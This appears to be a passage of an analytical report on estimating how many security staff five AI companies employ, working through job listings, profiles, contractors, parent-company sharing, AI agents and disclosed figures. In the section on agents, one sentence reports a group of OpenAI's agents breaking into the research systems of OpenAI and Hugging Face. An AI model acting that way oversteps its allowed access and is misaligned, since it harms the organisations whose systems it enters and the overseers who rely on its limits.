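A requirement for an active clearance also shows that the company expects to recruit from the government, the armed forces or contractors, since hardly anyone gets a clearance any other way. Huxiu similarly says that people can acquire counterintelligence experience and knowledge of state hacking groups almost only in intelligence and law enforcement.

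A clearance requirement does not show that classified work is under way, because a company can have employees cleared while it is still bidding for a contract. A listing that only prefers a clearance does not commit the company to anything. xAI's facility security officer was to search for secure rooms and to create and maintain the paperwork for the company's clearance, which could describe a new programme or an existing one. Anthropic more explicitly describes an industrial security team that "owns" the company's facility clearances and a specialist who is to add and remove people on classified contracts.

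A clearance requirement also does not show how large a team is. Anthropic's specialist listing gives a clue by describing the role as the "second hire" on the industrial security team since the programme began, but few listings include such a detail. The first hire was presumably the facility security officer, with whom the specialist will work closely. This count leaves out transfers and covers only one small group, which does not include the people who protect the model weights.

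Clearance requirements also make it harder to estimate headcount from openings. Few people have an active Top Secret clearance, so these jobs may take longer to fill than other security jobs. If so, an estimate that uses the average time to fill for ordinary listings will be too high. Some candidates have to wait for a clearance after accepting an offer, and the company may take the listing down when they accept, months before they start.

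A listing without a clearance requirement doesn't imply lax vetting, because companies can investigate applicants themselves. Huxiu quotes the chief security officer of Verkada, a maker of security cameras, who recommends that companies involved in national security check applicants' backgrounds, finances and social media, and keep checking their finances after they join. These checks may not appear in a job listing.

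### Former intelligence and law-enforcement staff

A career in an intelligence agency and a security clearance are separate signals. An engineer at a defence contractor may hold a Top Secret clearance without having worked for the government. A retired FBI agent's clearance may have lapsed. If the agent's last investigation is still current, a new employer may be able to restore access without a new one, but only for work that requires a clearance.

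According to the November 2026 Financial Times report that Constantin summarises, Anthropic's recruits from US intelligence work in "internal risk", watching the company's own staff, so they are core security staff. The summary does not give the jobs of OpenAI's recruits from the CIA, but Aristedes Mahairas, the FBI veteran who runs its corporate security, is also core staff. The newspaper relied on a person familiar with each company's plans, and the summary does not include the number of hires. Some of these recruits may be among the counterintelligence hires in Revelio's data, but there is no way to tell how many.

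Companies also hire former officials for reasons other than protecting the company. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) reports that AI companies are recruiting former senior agency figures faster, to win public contracts and reassure the administration. On 2 November, OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, to advise on how AI can strengthen national security and to help its teams understand what national security institutions need. Driscoll would stand out in a search for staff with a government background, even though the job is not to protect OpenAI.

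An outsider reading profiles should therefore record each person's past employer and present duties separately, and use only the duties to decide whether the person counts towards headcount. For example, a former CIA officer belongs in the core team if they investigate leaks, but not if they sell to the Pentagon. If a profile gives the person's background but not their duties, which is likely for people trained to be discreet, they should be included in the high estimate but not the low one.

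## Security work done by people outside the count

An AI company can buy security work from contractors, or get it from a parent company, a cloud provider or AI agents. Job listings and profiles record very little of this work. A headcount should include employees who joined without an advertisement or who hide their profiles, but not most of the people described below, because somebody else employs them. However, a company that relies heavily on them will look less protected than it is if it is judged by headcount alone.

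### Guards, monitoring firms and investigators

Many companies hire guards through a contractor. They may also pay a monitoring firm to watch for alarms, keep an incident-response firm on call for serious break-ins, and use investigators to check job applicants. These firms advertise the jobs on their own careers pages, and their staff usually list the firm as their employer on LinkedIn.

The five AI companies reveal little about which of these services they buy. According to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial-news site 华尔街见闻, Anthropic has kept its clerical departments small partly by outsourcing the handling of service requests. That shows some willingness to outsource, but it is not evidence about security work.

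The invented company with 600 employees and 30 core security staff gives a sense of the scale. A *full-time equivalent* is the work one person does in a year, taken here as 46 weeks of 40 hours.

| Service | Assumption | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Guards | Two posts, day and night | 9.5 |
| Monitoring | One analyst on every shift, shared with three other clients | 1.2 |
| Background checks | 300 new hires, four hours each | 0.7 |
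| Hired attackers who test the defences | Two tests a year, four people for three weeks each | 0.5 |
| Incident response | One break-in, six people for three weeks | 0.4 |

Contractors add about 12 people's work to the core team's 30, and guards do more than three-quarters of that added work. A company that outsources its guards will therefore seem to have a much smaller team than an identical company that employs them. The simplest remedy is to leave guards out of the comparison, or to add an estimate of the guards at the company that outsources them.

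The other services add less than three full-time equivalents, but they can save a company from hiring more people than that. The invented company would need nearly five analysts to monitor its own alarms around the clock. The monitoring firm provides the same cover with 1.2 full-time equivalents because each of its analysts serves four clients.

All of these gaps make the count too low, and only contract staff who name the AI company as their employer inflate it.

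### Testers and bug hunters

Penetration testers attack a company's systems with its permission and report the weaknesses they find. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it was preparing its next "security sprint", a short, intensive search for flaws, with a firm called Cathedral. Cathedral's researchers will work with OpenAI's teams to test OpenAI's defences with its own models.

Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, put 25 engineers, about a fifth of its workforce, on a five-day sprint for an OpenAI programme that fixes flaws in open-source software, according to *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs*. That is 25 weeks of work, or about half a full-time equivalent over a year. The engineers were not working on OpenAI's own systems, but even if they had been, the sprint would hardly change an annual estimate of its security staff.

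OpenAI's own sprints could mislead an outsider more. The company mobilised more than 250 people for one of them, according to *Defense Factory*, which describes OpenAI's automated system for finding and fixing flaws. The sprint covered the whole company, so many of the 250 were probably engineers fixing their own products rather than members of the security team. If each of the 250 spent a week on it, the sprint took the equivalent of just over five people working full time for a year.

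Bug-bounty researchers are independent hackers who get paid for the flaws they find and report. OpenAI now pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). It also pays bonuses for clear, well-evidenced reports and to researchers who keep contributing.

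Dividing bounty payments by a salary converts them into an equivalent number of staff. Thinknum found that OpenAI's advertised security jobs paid $407,500 on average, so 14 critical flaws at $30,000 each would cost about as much as one employee. This conversion is unreliable because reward amounts change. In November, the midpoints of OpenAI's reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, so the same reports would appear to be worth four times as many staff. Spending also leaves out the hours of everyone who searched and found nothing.

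Bounties also create work inside the company, because somebody has to check each report and fix any real flaws. An outsider should describe a bounty programme separately rather than convert it into headcount.

### Cloud providers

OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The provider's staff guard the buildings, repair the machines, destroy old disks and maintain the software that separates one customer's data from another's. The AI company protects its own accounts, code and data. The security of model weights depends on both groups, since a thief could get them through a careless engineer at the AI company or a corrupt technician at the data centre.

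The provider's share of the work could easily be larger than the AI company's. A site with ten guard posts needs about 47 guards to staff them day and night. If the provider built the site for one AI company, all 47 protect that company's models. If hundreds of customers share the site, only a small fraction of the guards' work should count. In 2024 Microsoft said it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on security. That figure covered all of Microsoft's products, so outsiders can't tell how much of the work protected OpenAI, but even 1% would be the equivalent of 340 full-time engineers.

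A company that rents its computers needs fewer security staff than one that owns them. xAI built its own data centres in Memphis, and Google and Meta run theirs, so they have to employ or contract people for work that cloud providers do for OpenAI and Anthropic. The difference may be shrinking. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* describes security as a cornerstone of the design of Stargate, the company's data-centre project, so some of OpenAI's own staff presumably work on its security.

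### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google's central security teams protect the whole company, including DeepMind, whose researchers depend on Google's networks and data centres. Counting only the security staff who name DeepMind as their employer misses nearly all of these people, but counting everyone in security at Google gives far too high a number. That count includes the people who protect Gmail, YouTube and Android. It also includes consultants from Mandiant, an incident-response firm Google bought in 2022, who investigate break-ins at other companies rather than protecting Google.

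Meta's AI laboratory has no separate company name for security staff to put on their profiles, so a count limited to people who mention the laboratory could come out close to zero. Somebody must still control access to the closed building that Constantin describes. Counting all of Meta's security staff would be far too broad, as it is at Google.

xAI has the same problem twice. Its own security team also protects the X social network, which it absorbed in 2025. A count limited to xAI is therefore partly a count of people who protect a social network. Above xAI is SpaceX, whose security staff also have to protect rocket designs, launch sites and the Starlink satellites. How much of xAI's protection SpaceX has taken over since the merger is not public. If SpaceX merges with Tesla, the combined security team will protect car factories as well.

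### Dividing shared staff

To compare a laboratory inside a larger firm with an independent company, an outsider has to give the laboratory a share of the parent's security staff. The estimate is

H = D + aS

where D is the number of security staff who work only for the laboratory, S is the number who serve the whole firm, and a is the laboratory's share of their work.

Suppose a parent company has 80,000 employees and spends $100 billion a year. Its laboratory has 4,000 employees and, because chips are expensive, spends $30 billion. The laboratory has 40 security staff of its own, and the parent has 1,600 who serve the whole company.

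| Method | Laboratory's share (a) | Estimate (H) |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's own staff only | 0% | 40 |
| Divided by employees | 5% | 120 |
| Divided by spending | 30% | 520 |
| Whole firm | 100% | 1,640 |

Dividing security staff among departments by number of employees suits work that grows with the number of people, such as protecting laptops and logins, guarding offices and investigating insiders. It probably assigns too few to a laboratory, whose secrets are worth more to a thief than those of most departments. Dividing by spending puts more emphasis on the expensive machines that hold the model weights, but the laboratory's share would rise if it bought a few billion dollars' worth of chips, even if nobody did any more security work.

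Using both methods works better if the outsider can sort the parent's staff by job. Suppose that 600 of the 1,600 protect offices, laptops and accounts, 400 protect data centres, and 600 protect products unrelated to the laboratory. The laboratory's share of the first group is 5%, or 30 people. Its share of the second is 120 people if it uses 30% of the computing power, and its share of the third is zero. Adding the laboratory's own 40 staff gives a total of 190.

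Sorting the parent's staff relies on profiles or listings, so it is subject to the errors in both. If their titles are vague, it is better to publish the two totals, 40 and 1,640, and explain what each includes than to divide the staff. That range is accurate but too wide for ranking companies.

Even a well-chosen share of the parent firm's security staff can mislead, because some security work can't be divided. If a control room monitors the whole firm at night, the laboratory is covered all night, even if the estimate assigns it only 5% of the staff. An independent company would have to hire nearly five people to cover the same hours. But a laboratory inside a large firm may also be exposed to mistakes by tens of thousands of colleagues, any of whom might let an intruder into a shared network.

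### AI agents

AI agents now do some of the work that security staff used to do, and they appear in neither listings nor profiles. The best figures on how much work agents do at an AI company come from Anthropic's study of its own workforce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, were working six hours for every hour employees worked.

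Accounts of the study disagree about when agents overtook employees. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026), which relies on the Guardian's coverage, gives May 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (2026) gives March. According to 华尔街见闻, the March date is based on both interactive agents and agents that run on their own. The May date may be for interactive agents alone, which would explain the difference.

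Treating these hours as staff would be a mistake. At six to one, a security team of 30 would have the equivalent of 180 more people, but Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents spent 80% of their session time waiting for a human. If the six hours include the waiting, only 1.2 of them were work. An hour of an agent's work may also be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the Guardian that no outside auditor had assessed the study and that it reads like the work of a company that wants to sell shares; Anthropic went public the following month.

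The study is also about the whole company. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) repeats some of its departmental figures, but none for security. Marketing and communications staff would need 12 hours to read everything their agents write in a week, finance and accounting staff 43, and engineers and researchers 424, more than twice the number of hours in a week. Infrastructure, probably the closest department to security, has the highest share of work that consists of managing agents, at 29%.

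Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, writes in *The Defender's Window* that AI now assesses almost all of the company's security alerts before any person sees them. OpenAI is also connecting the alerts to automatic responses within set limits, while people still make the decisions with the largest consequences. This is a company's account of its own defences, written to persuade other companies to do the same, and it contains no figure for the hours saved.

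Suppose that eight detection engineers spend 60% of their time on the first assessment of alerts. That leaves 3.2 people's worth of time for everything else, such as hunting for intruders who set off no alarm. If AI takes over the first assessments, and checking its work takes a tenth of the time they used to take, the engineers have about 7.5 people's worth of time for other work. That is more than twice as much as before, with no change in headcount.

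A company can also spend money on AI in place of salaries. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that in a single run, an automated system confirmed 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system on most servers, and wrote a patch for each. Any of the flaws could let someone with limited access to a machine take control of it. The run cost $1.2 million at the prices OpenAI charges customers, about what three of its security staff would earn in a year at the average advertised pay. To match the run in that year, each of the three would have to find, confirm and patch more than one flaw every working day. The comparison favors the AI in one respect, because the $1.2 million excludes the pay of the people who built the system. The flaws were in public software that OpenAI does not own, but the company uses the same approach on its own code.

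### Why headcount is now a poorer measure

Headcount was a reasonable guide to security effort when engineers at different companies did roughly the same amount of work. It is a worse guide now, because the work each person gets done depends on how many AI agents they use and how well, and companies do not publish that. Two teams of 40 may differ in output by a large factor. Headcount is also less reliable for comparisons over time. If Anthropic had the same number of security staff today as in early 2024, it would probably still be getting much more security work done.

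Agents also create work for security teams. Anthropic's software engineers submit five times as many code changes as they did six months earlier, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and somebody or something has to check all of that code for flaws. Agents need logins and permissions, which the security team has to control. They can also be intruders. Brockman describes a group of OpenAI's agents breaking into the research systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The number of security staff per employee, a common way to compare companies, leaves out the agents that the staff have to watch, whether it is calculated for an AI company or for its parent.

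Estimates based on job openings may be the first to become inaccurate. In an internal survey in April, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers had hired fewer people because of AI, according to 华尔街见闻. If security managers did the same, their team would advertise fewer jobs while getting more done. An outsider who estimated the team's size from its openings, assuming the old growth rate, would get too low a number. Unadvertised transfers into the team make the underestimate worse. People who had been at Anthropic for at least a year were 50% more likely to change departments in any month of 2026 than in 2025.

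Published security results are hard to use as an alternative to counting staff. On its Defense Factory page, OpenAI charts how many of its most serious flaws it marked as fixed each week, but warns that this doesn't prove the fixes are in place or have been independently checked. The number could also rise either because the company is fixing flaws faster or because it had more of them to fix.

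## Estimates for the five companies, checked against what they disclose

Job listings and professional profiles each miss some people. An outsider with two separate lists of a company's security staff can estimate from their overlap how many people are on neither, then compare the result with the company's disclosures. Anthropic has disclosed enough to support a wide range for its team size. The evidence on OpenAI supports only a minimum, and the published counts do not cover Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta.

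### Estimating from two lists

The method comes from ecology, where biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging them and putting them back. If a fifth of the fish in a later catch have tags, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake.

For a security team, one list can come from career profiles and the other from conference talks and the bylines on technical articles. Suppose an outsider finds 60 core security staff through profiles and 25 through talks and bylines, and 12 people are on both lists. Profiles then cover 12 of the 25 speakers and authors, or 48%. If they cover the same share of the whole team, the team has 60 / 0.48 = 125 people. In general,

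N = n1 × n2 / m

where n1 and n2 are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of people on both. The two lists here contain 73 different people, so the estimate implies another 52 whom the outsider has not found. Job listings can't serve as one of the lists because they don't name anybody.

A small overlap makes the estimate unstable. The estimate would be 167 with nine people on both lists and 100 with 15. Even if every assumption holds, a standard calculation gives a range of roughly 80 to 160.

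Both lists also have to describe the same team on the same date. Talks stay online for years after the speaker changes jobs, so old talks make the estimate too high. If five of the 25 speakers have left the company, the correct estimate is 60 × 20 / 12, or 100 people. Missed matches also make the estimate too high. If one of the 12 people on both lists uses a nickname on LinkedIn and the outsider doesn't connect the two names, the estimate rises from 125 to 136.

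The more serious error makes the estimate too low. The method assumes that having a profile and giving talks are unrelated, but people who like publicity tend to do both. Suppose a team of 200 is half outgoing engineers and half discreet investigators and guards. Of the engineers, 55 have profiles, 24 give talks and 13 do both. Of the others, five have profiles and one gives talks. The outsider again finds 60 people through profiles and 25 through talks, with 13 on both lists, and estimates a team of 115, which is 85 too few.

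Splitting the lists by role shows the problem. The engineers alone give an estimate of 55 × 24 / 13, or about 102, which is nearly right. In the discreet half of the team, no one appears on both lists, so the formula would divide by zero, and the outsider should report that this part of the team can't be estimated.

Contractors such as agency guards rarely appear on either list, so N covers only people the company employs directly. Staff shared between a laboratory and its parent company also need a separate calculation.

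Nobody appears to have published a two-list estimate for any of the five companies. Making one would take a few days and a temporary list of names.

### Carrying a range through

Most inputs to these estimates are uncertain, so an outsider should carry a low and a high value for each one through the whole calculation. For example, if six of the 60 profiles might belong to people who have left, the outsider should do the calculation once with 54 and once with 60.

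When an estimate has several inputs, combining all the low values and then all the high ones exaggerates the uncertainty. Suppose the central estimate is 100 people and each of three inputs could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Combining the extremes gives a range of 30 to 338. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the likely range is about 50 to 200.

Counts of security staff based on profiles and talks often miss the same people, because someone who avoids publicity appears in neither. The true number is therefore more likely to be above a range based on these counts than below it.

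For example, profiles might give a range of 80 to 160 people and listings a range of 110 to 300. Publishing the overlap, 110 to 160, is justified only if both methods cover the same group on the same date and each range is almost certain to contain the true number. Otherwise the published range should be 80 to 300.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic employed about 5,300 people on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the numbers from the company's share-sale registration. Anthropic filed the original *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November, six days after the EconoTimes article, so the total is worth checking against the latest version. US rules normally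 require a company selling shares to state how many people it employs, but not how many of them work on security.

The best sources for the share of employees working in security are two older statements. Shortly before the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Anthropic published *Reflections on Our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a post about its rules for managing dangerous models. It wrote that "around 8% of all Anthropic employees" were working on "security-adjacent areas" and that it expected the share to grow as its models became more valuable to attackers.

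The 8% can be converted into a rough headcount. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* (2026) estimates from profiles that Anthropic had 1,026 staff in the second quarter of 2024. Revelio's estimate for the end of that year, 1,341, is 43% above the number in the filing. If its second-quarter estimate was too high by the same proportion, Anthropic had about 720 staff then, and 8% of that is a little under 60. This fits well with Ladish's understanding that the security team had "a few dozen" members in February 2024 and would soon double.

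In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, Anthropic expected that meeting its ASL-3 security standard would require "roughly 5-10% of employees" to be dedicated to "security and security-adjacent work". The standard aims to stop criminal gangs, corporate spies and ordinary insiders from stealing model weights. It does not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, or sophisticated insiders who can get access to the systems that process the weights.

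Anthropic adopted the standard in May 2025, as it announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Its policy expected the standard to require roughly 5% to 10% of staff to work on security, but the announcement doesn't show whether Anthropic had that many or had found that it needed fewer.

Five to ten percent of 5,300 employees is 265 to 530 people. This range includes security-adjacent staff, who should not be counted in the core team, so the core team has at most 530 people.

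Security's share of Anthropic's staff may have changed since then. Anthropic has replaced Version 2.2 with a rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and it now hires far more salespeople, which lowers the share. But Ma reported 33 counterintelligence hires for 2026, which suggests that Anthropic now worries about the states and sophisticated insiders that the 2025 standard left out. There is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

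Anthropic says it redacted parts of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), a list of safety and security goals, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. All full-time employees can read the complete version.

Politis' *Anthropic Hires 32 Experts to Stop Its Own AI From Causing Catastrophe* reports that Anthropic already employs "hundreds of staff". This doesn't confirm the estimate of 265 to 530, because the article is about preventing customers from misusing Anthropic's models, which is trust and safety work rather than security.

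### The low end for Anthropic

Core security accounted for 11 to 14 of Anthropic's roughly 430 openings in May, or 2.6% to 3.3%. Applying that share to Revelio's June total of 4,747 employees gives a team of about 120 to 155. A count of a dozen openings can easily vary by three or four by chance, which widens the range to about 85 to 195. The estimate still leaves out guards and insider-risk investigators.

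This shortcut overstates the size of a team that is growing faster than its company, but Anthropic had only about 600 employees in early 2024 and has grown more than eightfold since. A team of 36 that kept pace with the company would have about 300 people now. If the team has grown more slowly than the company, the shortcut's figure is too low. A core team of well under 100 is therefore hard to believe, unless security hiring lagged for two years and has only recently begun to catch up.

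A second estimate gives a similar number. If the 36 people of early 2024 doubled to 72 as planned, and the company then added only counterintelligence staff, it would have at least 95 people. This figure uses the most cautious interpretation of Revelio's counterintelligence data, which is that the data are counts of job advertisements and that half of those advertisements led to no hire.

The names of Anthropic's security teams are also consistent with this estimate. *Team Pillars*, a guide for job candidates hosted outside Anthropic's own website, describes nine technical teams, including ones for application security, identity and secrets, incident response, and hardware and operating system security. It also mentions compliance and corporate IT without describing them. If each of the nine teams had five to ten people, the total would be 45 to 90. But the guide gives no team sizes, and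 it is unconfirmed that Anthropic wrote it, so it can only support an estimate based on other sources.

The narrowest range this evidence supports for the core team is about 100 to 530 people. The lower half of that range is more likely, because the high end includes adjacent staff.

### Testing the methods on Anthropic's total

Anthropic's total headcount is now public, so outsiders can test their methods on the whole company before using them to estimate one team. The formula for converting openings into headcount does badly on this test. With 430 openings, 146% growth, 11% attrition and three months to fill each job, it gives a total of about 1,100 people, less than a quarter of the true figure. With 12 security openings and the other inputs unchanged, it gives a security team of about 30, which is smaller than the team Ladish described in 2024.

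Revelio's data on postings suggest two reasons. First, a typical posting stays up for about 2.3 months, not three, since Revelio found 954 active postings at Anthropic in 2026 and 422 new ones a month. Second, Anthropic seems to hire more than one person per opening. By Revelio's count, its staff grew by 1,613 in the first half of 2026, which implies about 1,800 hires after accounting for people who left. That is about 0.7 hires for each of the 2,532 postings it published in those months. But Revelio probably counts a job once for each city, since its 954 active postings are more than twice the 430 openings on Anthropic's website in May. Adjusting for that gives about 1.6 hires per opening. Security may differ from the company average, but 1.6 is a better starting point than one.

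Profile totals are more accurate on this test. In June 2026 Revelio put Anthropic's staff at 4,747, and the number had been rising by about 750 a quarter. At that rate, it would reach roughly 5,500 by the end of September, 4% above the 5,300 in the filing. The error at the end of 2024 was ten times as large.

Some of the remaining error probably comes from including people who don't work for Anthropic. Revelio counts 133 Anthropic employees in Sub-Saharan Africa, with median pay of $14,000, and another 39 in North Africa on about the same pay. Many of these may be data labellers who name Anthropic as their employer.

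An accurate total headcount doesn't guarantee an accurate count of security staff. Revelio's page divides Anthropic's staff into only three groups: 36.3% in sales and marketing, 34.5% in finance and operations, and 29.1% in engineering. Security staff could be in any of them. The finance and operations share is about twice the combined share that SignalFire found for finance, legal, and human resources at six AI companies, so "operations" must cover a lot of other work.

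Job titles don't help much either. An article on the developer site BestHub reports that 80% of Anthropic's engineers have the title "Member of Technical Staff". If the same share of its security engineers have it, a title search would find only one in five of them.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's security team is harder to estimate because there is no reliable figure even for the company's total staff. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* (2026) gives 10,021 for June 2026, while Palazzolo's *OpenAI Org Chart* (2026), last updated on 16 July, gives roughly 4,500. The jobs site TrueUp gives 7,000. Unify's *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2026) gives a total of 2,659 but also puts 5,012 employees in New York, so its figures are unusable.

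The 4,500 figure is probably out of date. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*, which draws on the Financial Times, gives it as the starting point of a plan to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026 by hiring about 12 people a day. Hiring the extra 3,500 people at that pace would take about 290 days, so the figure dates from around the middle of March. If OpenAI kept to the plan, it had about 5,800 employees at the end of June, when Revelio counted 10,021.

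Revelio's total is therefore about 70% too high, or OpenAI grew much faster than it planned. Data labellers in poorer countries can explain only a small part of the gap, because Revelio places 7,457 of the 10,021 in North America. Former employees, American contractors and people who exaggerate their links with OpenAI may account for the rest. Revelio also splits the staff between legal entities. It files most of them under OpenAI Foundation, which it classes as a financial services company. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?* (2025) lists another 464 under a different entity.

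A total that high would make the coverage rate about 170%, which is impossible, and the security profiles probably include some of the people who inflate the total.

The listings show eight or nine openings with the title "Security Engineer" in May, out of roughly 700. Eight in 700 is 1.1%. If the same share of staff held that title, there would be about 50 in a company of 4,500 and 90 in one of 8,000. Counting only one job title makes these figures too low, though fast growth in the team would inflate them. Ma reports 31 counterintelligence hires at OpenAI in 2025 and 2026, which also suggests at least a few dozen core staff.

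There is no comparable evidence for an upper limit. Applying Anthropic's 5% to 10% would give a range from 225 people in a company of 4,500 to 800 in one of 8,000. OpenAI has not said that it aims for the same share, so this range does not belong in an estimate of its team.

### A number to discard

*AI Security Engineer at OpenAI*, a page on a careers site, gives a team size estimate of "30 to 50 security engineers". It does not give a source or date for the estimate, or explain whom it includes.

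The rest of the page suggests that it is old or was assembled from old material. It lists more than 100 million weekly users for ChatGPT and a valuation of over $150 billion for OpenAI, although Unify gives $852 billion for April 2026. Its top figure for total cash pay, $290,000, is far below the $407,500 average that Thinknum found in OpenAI's security job advertisements. Its job description also includes detecting harmful content and stopping users from bypassing the model's safeguards, neither of which is core security work.

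The range of 30 to 50 is more likely to mislead than an absurd one because it looks believable. It is close to the minimum of a few dozen that the listings suggest, but that should not increase confidence in either figure. The range is given without a method, so it may be a guess or a copy of somebody else's estimate. If several careers sites repeat it, that is no better evidence than one site giving it.

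### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and SpaceX are publicly traded, so they have to publish their headcount, but only for the whole firm.

A fresh count of listings would help less at DeepMind than at Anthropic, because DeepMind advertises so few jobs. It had about 67 openings in May. If 3% of them were in security, as at Anthropic, that would be about two. A count of two on a single day is consistent with a long-run average anywhere from about 0.25 to 7, so the highest estimate of the team's size would be nearly 30 times the lowest. An average over several months would be more precise.

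If 3% of xAI's roughly 250 openings were security jobs, there would be seven or eight, enough for a rough count, though the count would include jobs protecting the X social network. At Meta, an outsider would first have to separate the AI laboratory's jobs from the rest of the company's.

Court filings and whistleblower complaints are worth searching for all five companies, because former employees sometimes give a team's size in them. Someone who accuses a company of neglecting security has a reason to define the team narrowly, while the company has a reason to define it broadly. The figures may also be out of date, since cases often reach court years after the events, and a team may have quadrupled in that time.

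### The five companies compared

The ranges are for core security staff whom each company employs directly. They exclude contractors and any share of a parent company's staff.

| Company | Best listing evidence | Best profile evidence | Disclosed figure | Defensible range | Confidence and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11 to 14 core openings, May 2026 | 56 counterintelligence hires or advertisements, 2024 to November 2026 | About 5,300 staff, September 2026; about 8% in security-adjacent work, May 2024; 5–10% expected, May 2025 | About 100 to 530 | Low to moderate. The total is solid, but the shares are old and include adjacent staff |
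| OpenAI | 8 or 9 "Security Engineer" openings, May 2026 | 31 counterintelligence hires or advertisements, 2025 to November 2026 | None in the sources above | At least a few dozen, with no upper limit | Low. Even the total staff is uncertain, and the listings cover one job title |
| Google DeepMind | No security count; about 67 openings of all kinds, May 2026 | None | None in the sources above | No estimate possible | Too few openings, and Google's own teams may do much of the work |
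| xAI | No security count; about 250 openings of all kinds, May 2026 | None | None in the sources above | No estimate possible | Its team also protects X, and SpaceX may have taken over some of the work |
| Meta | None | None | None in the sources above | No estimate possible | Outsiders can't separate the AI laboratory's security staff from the rest of Meta's |
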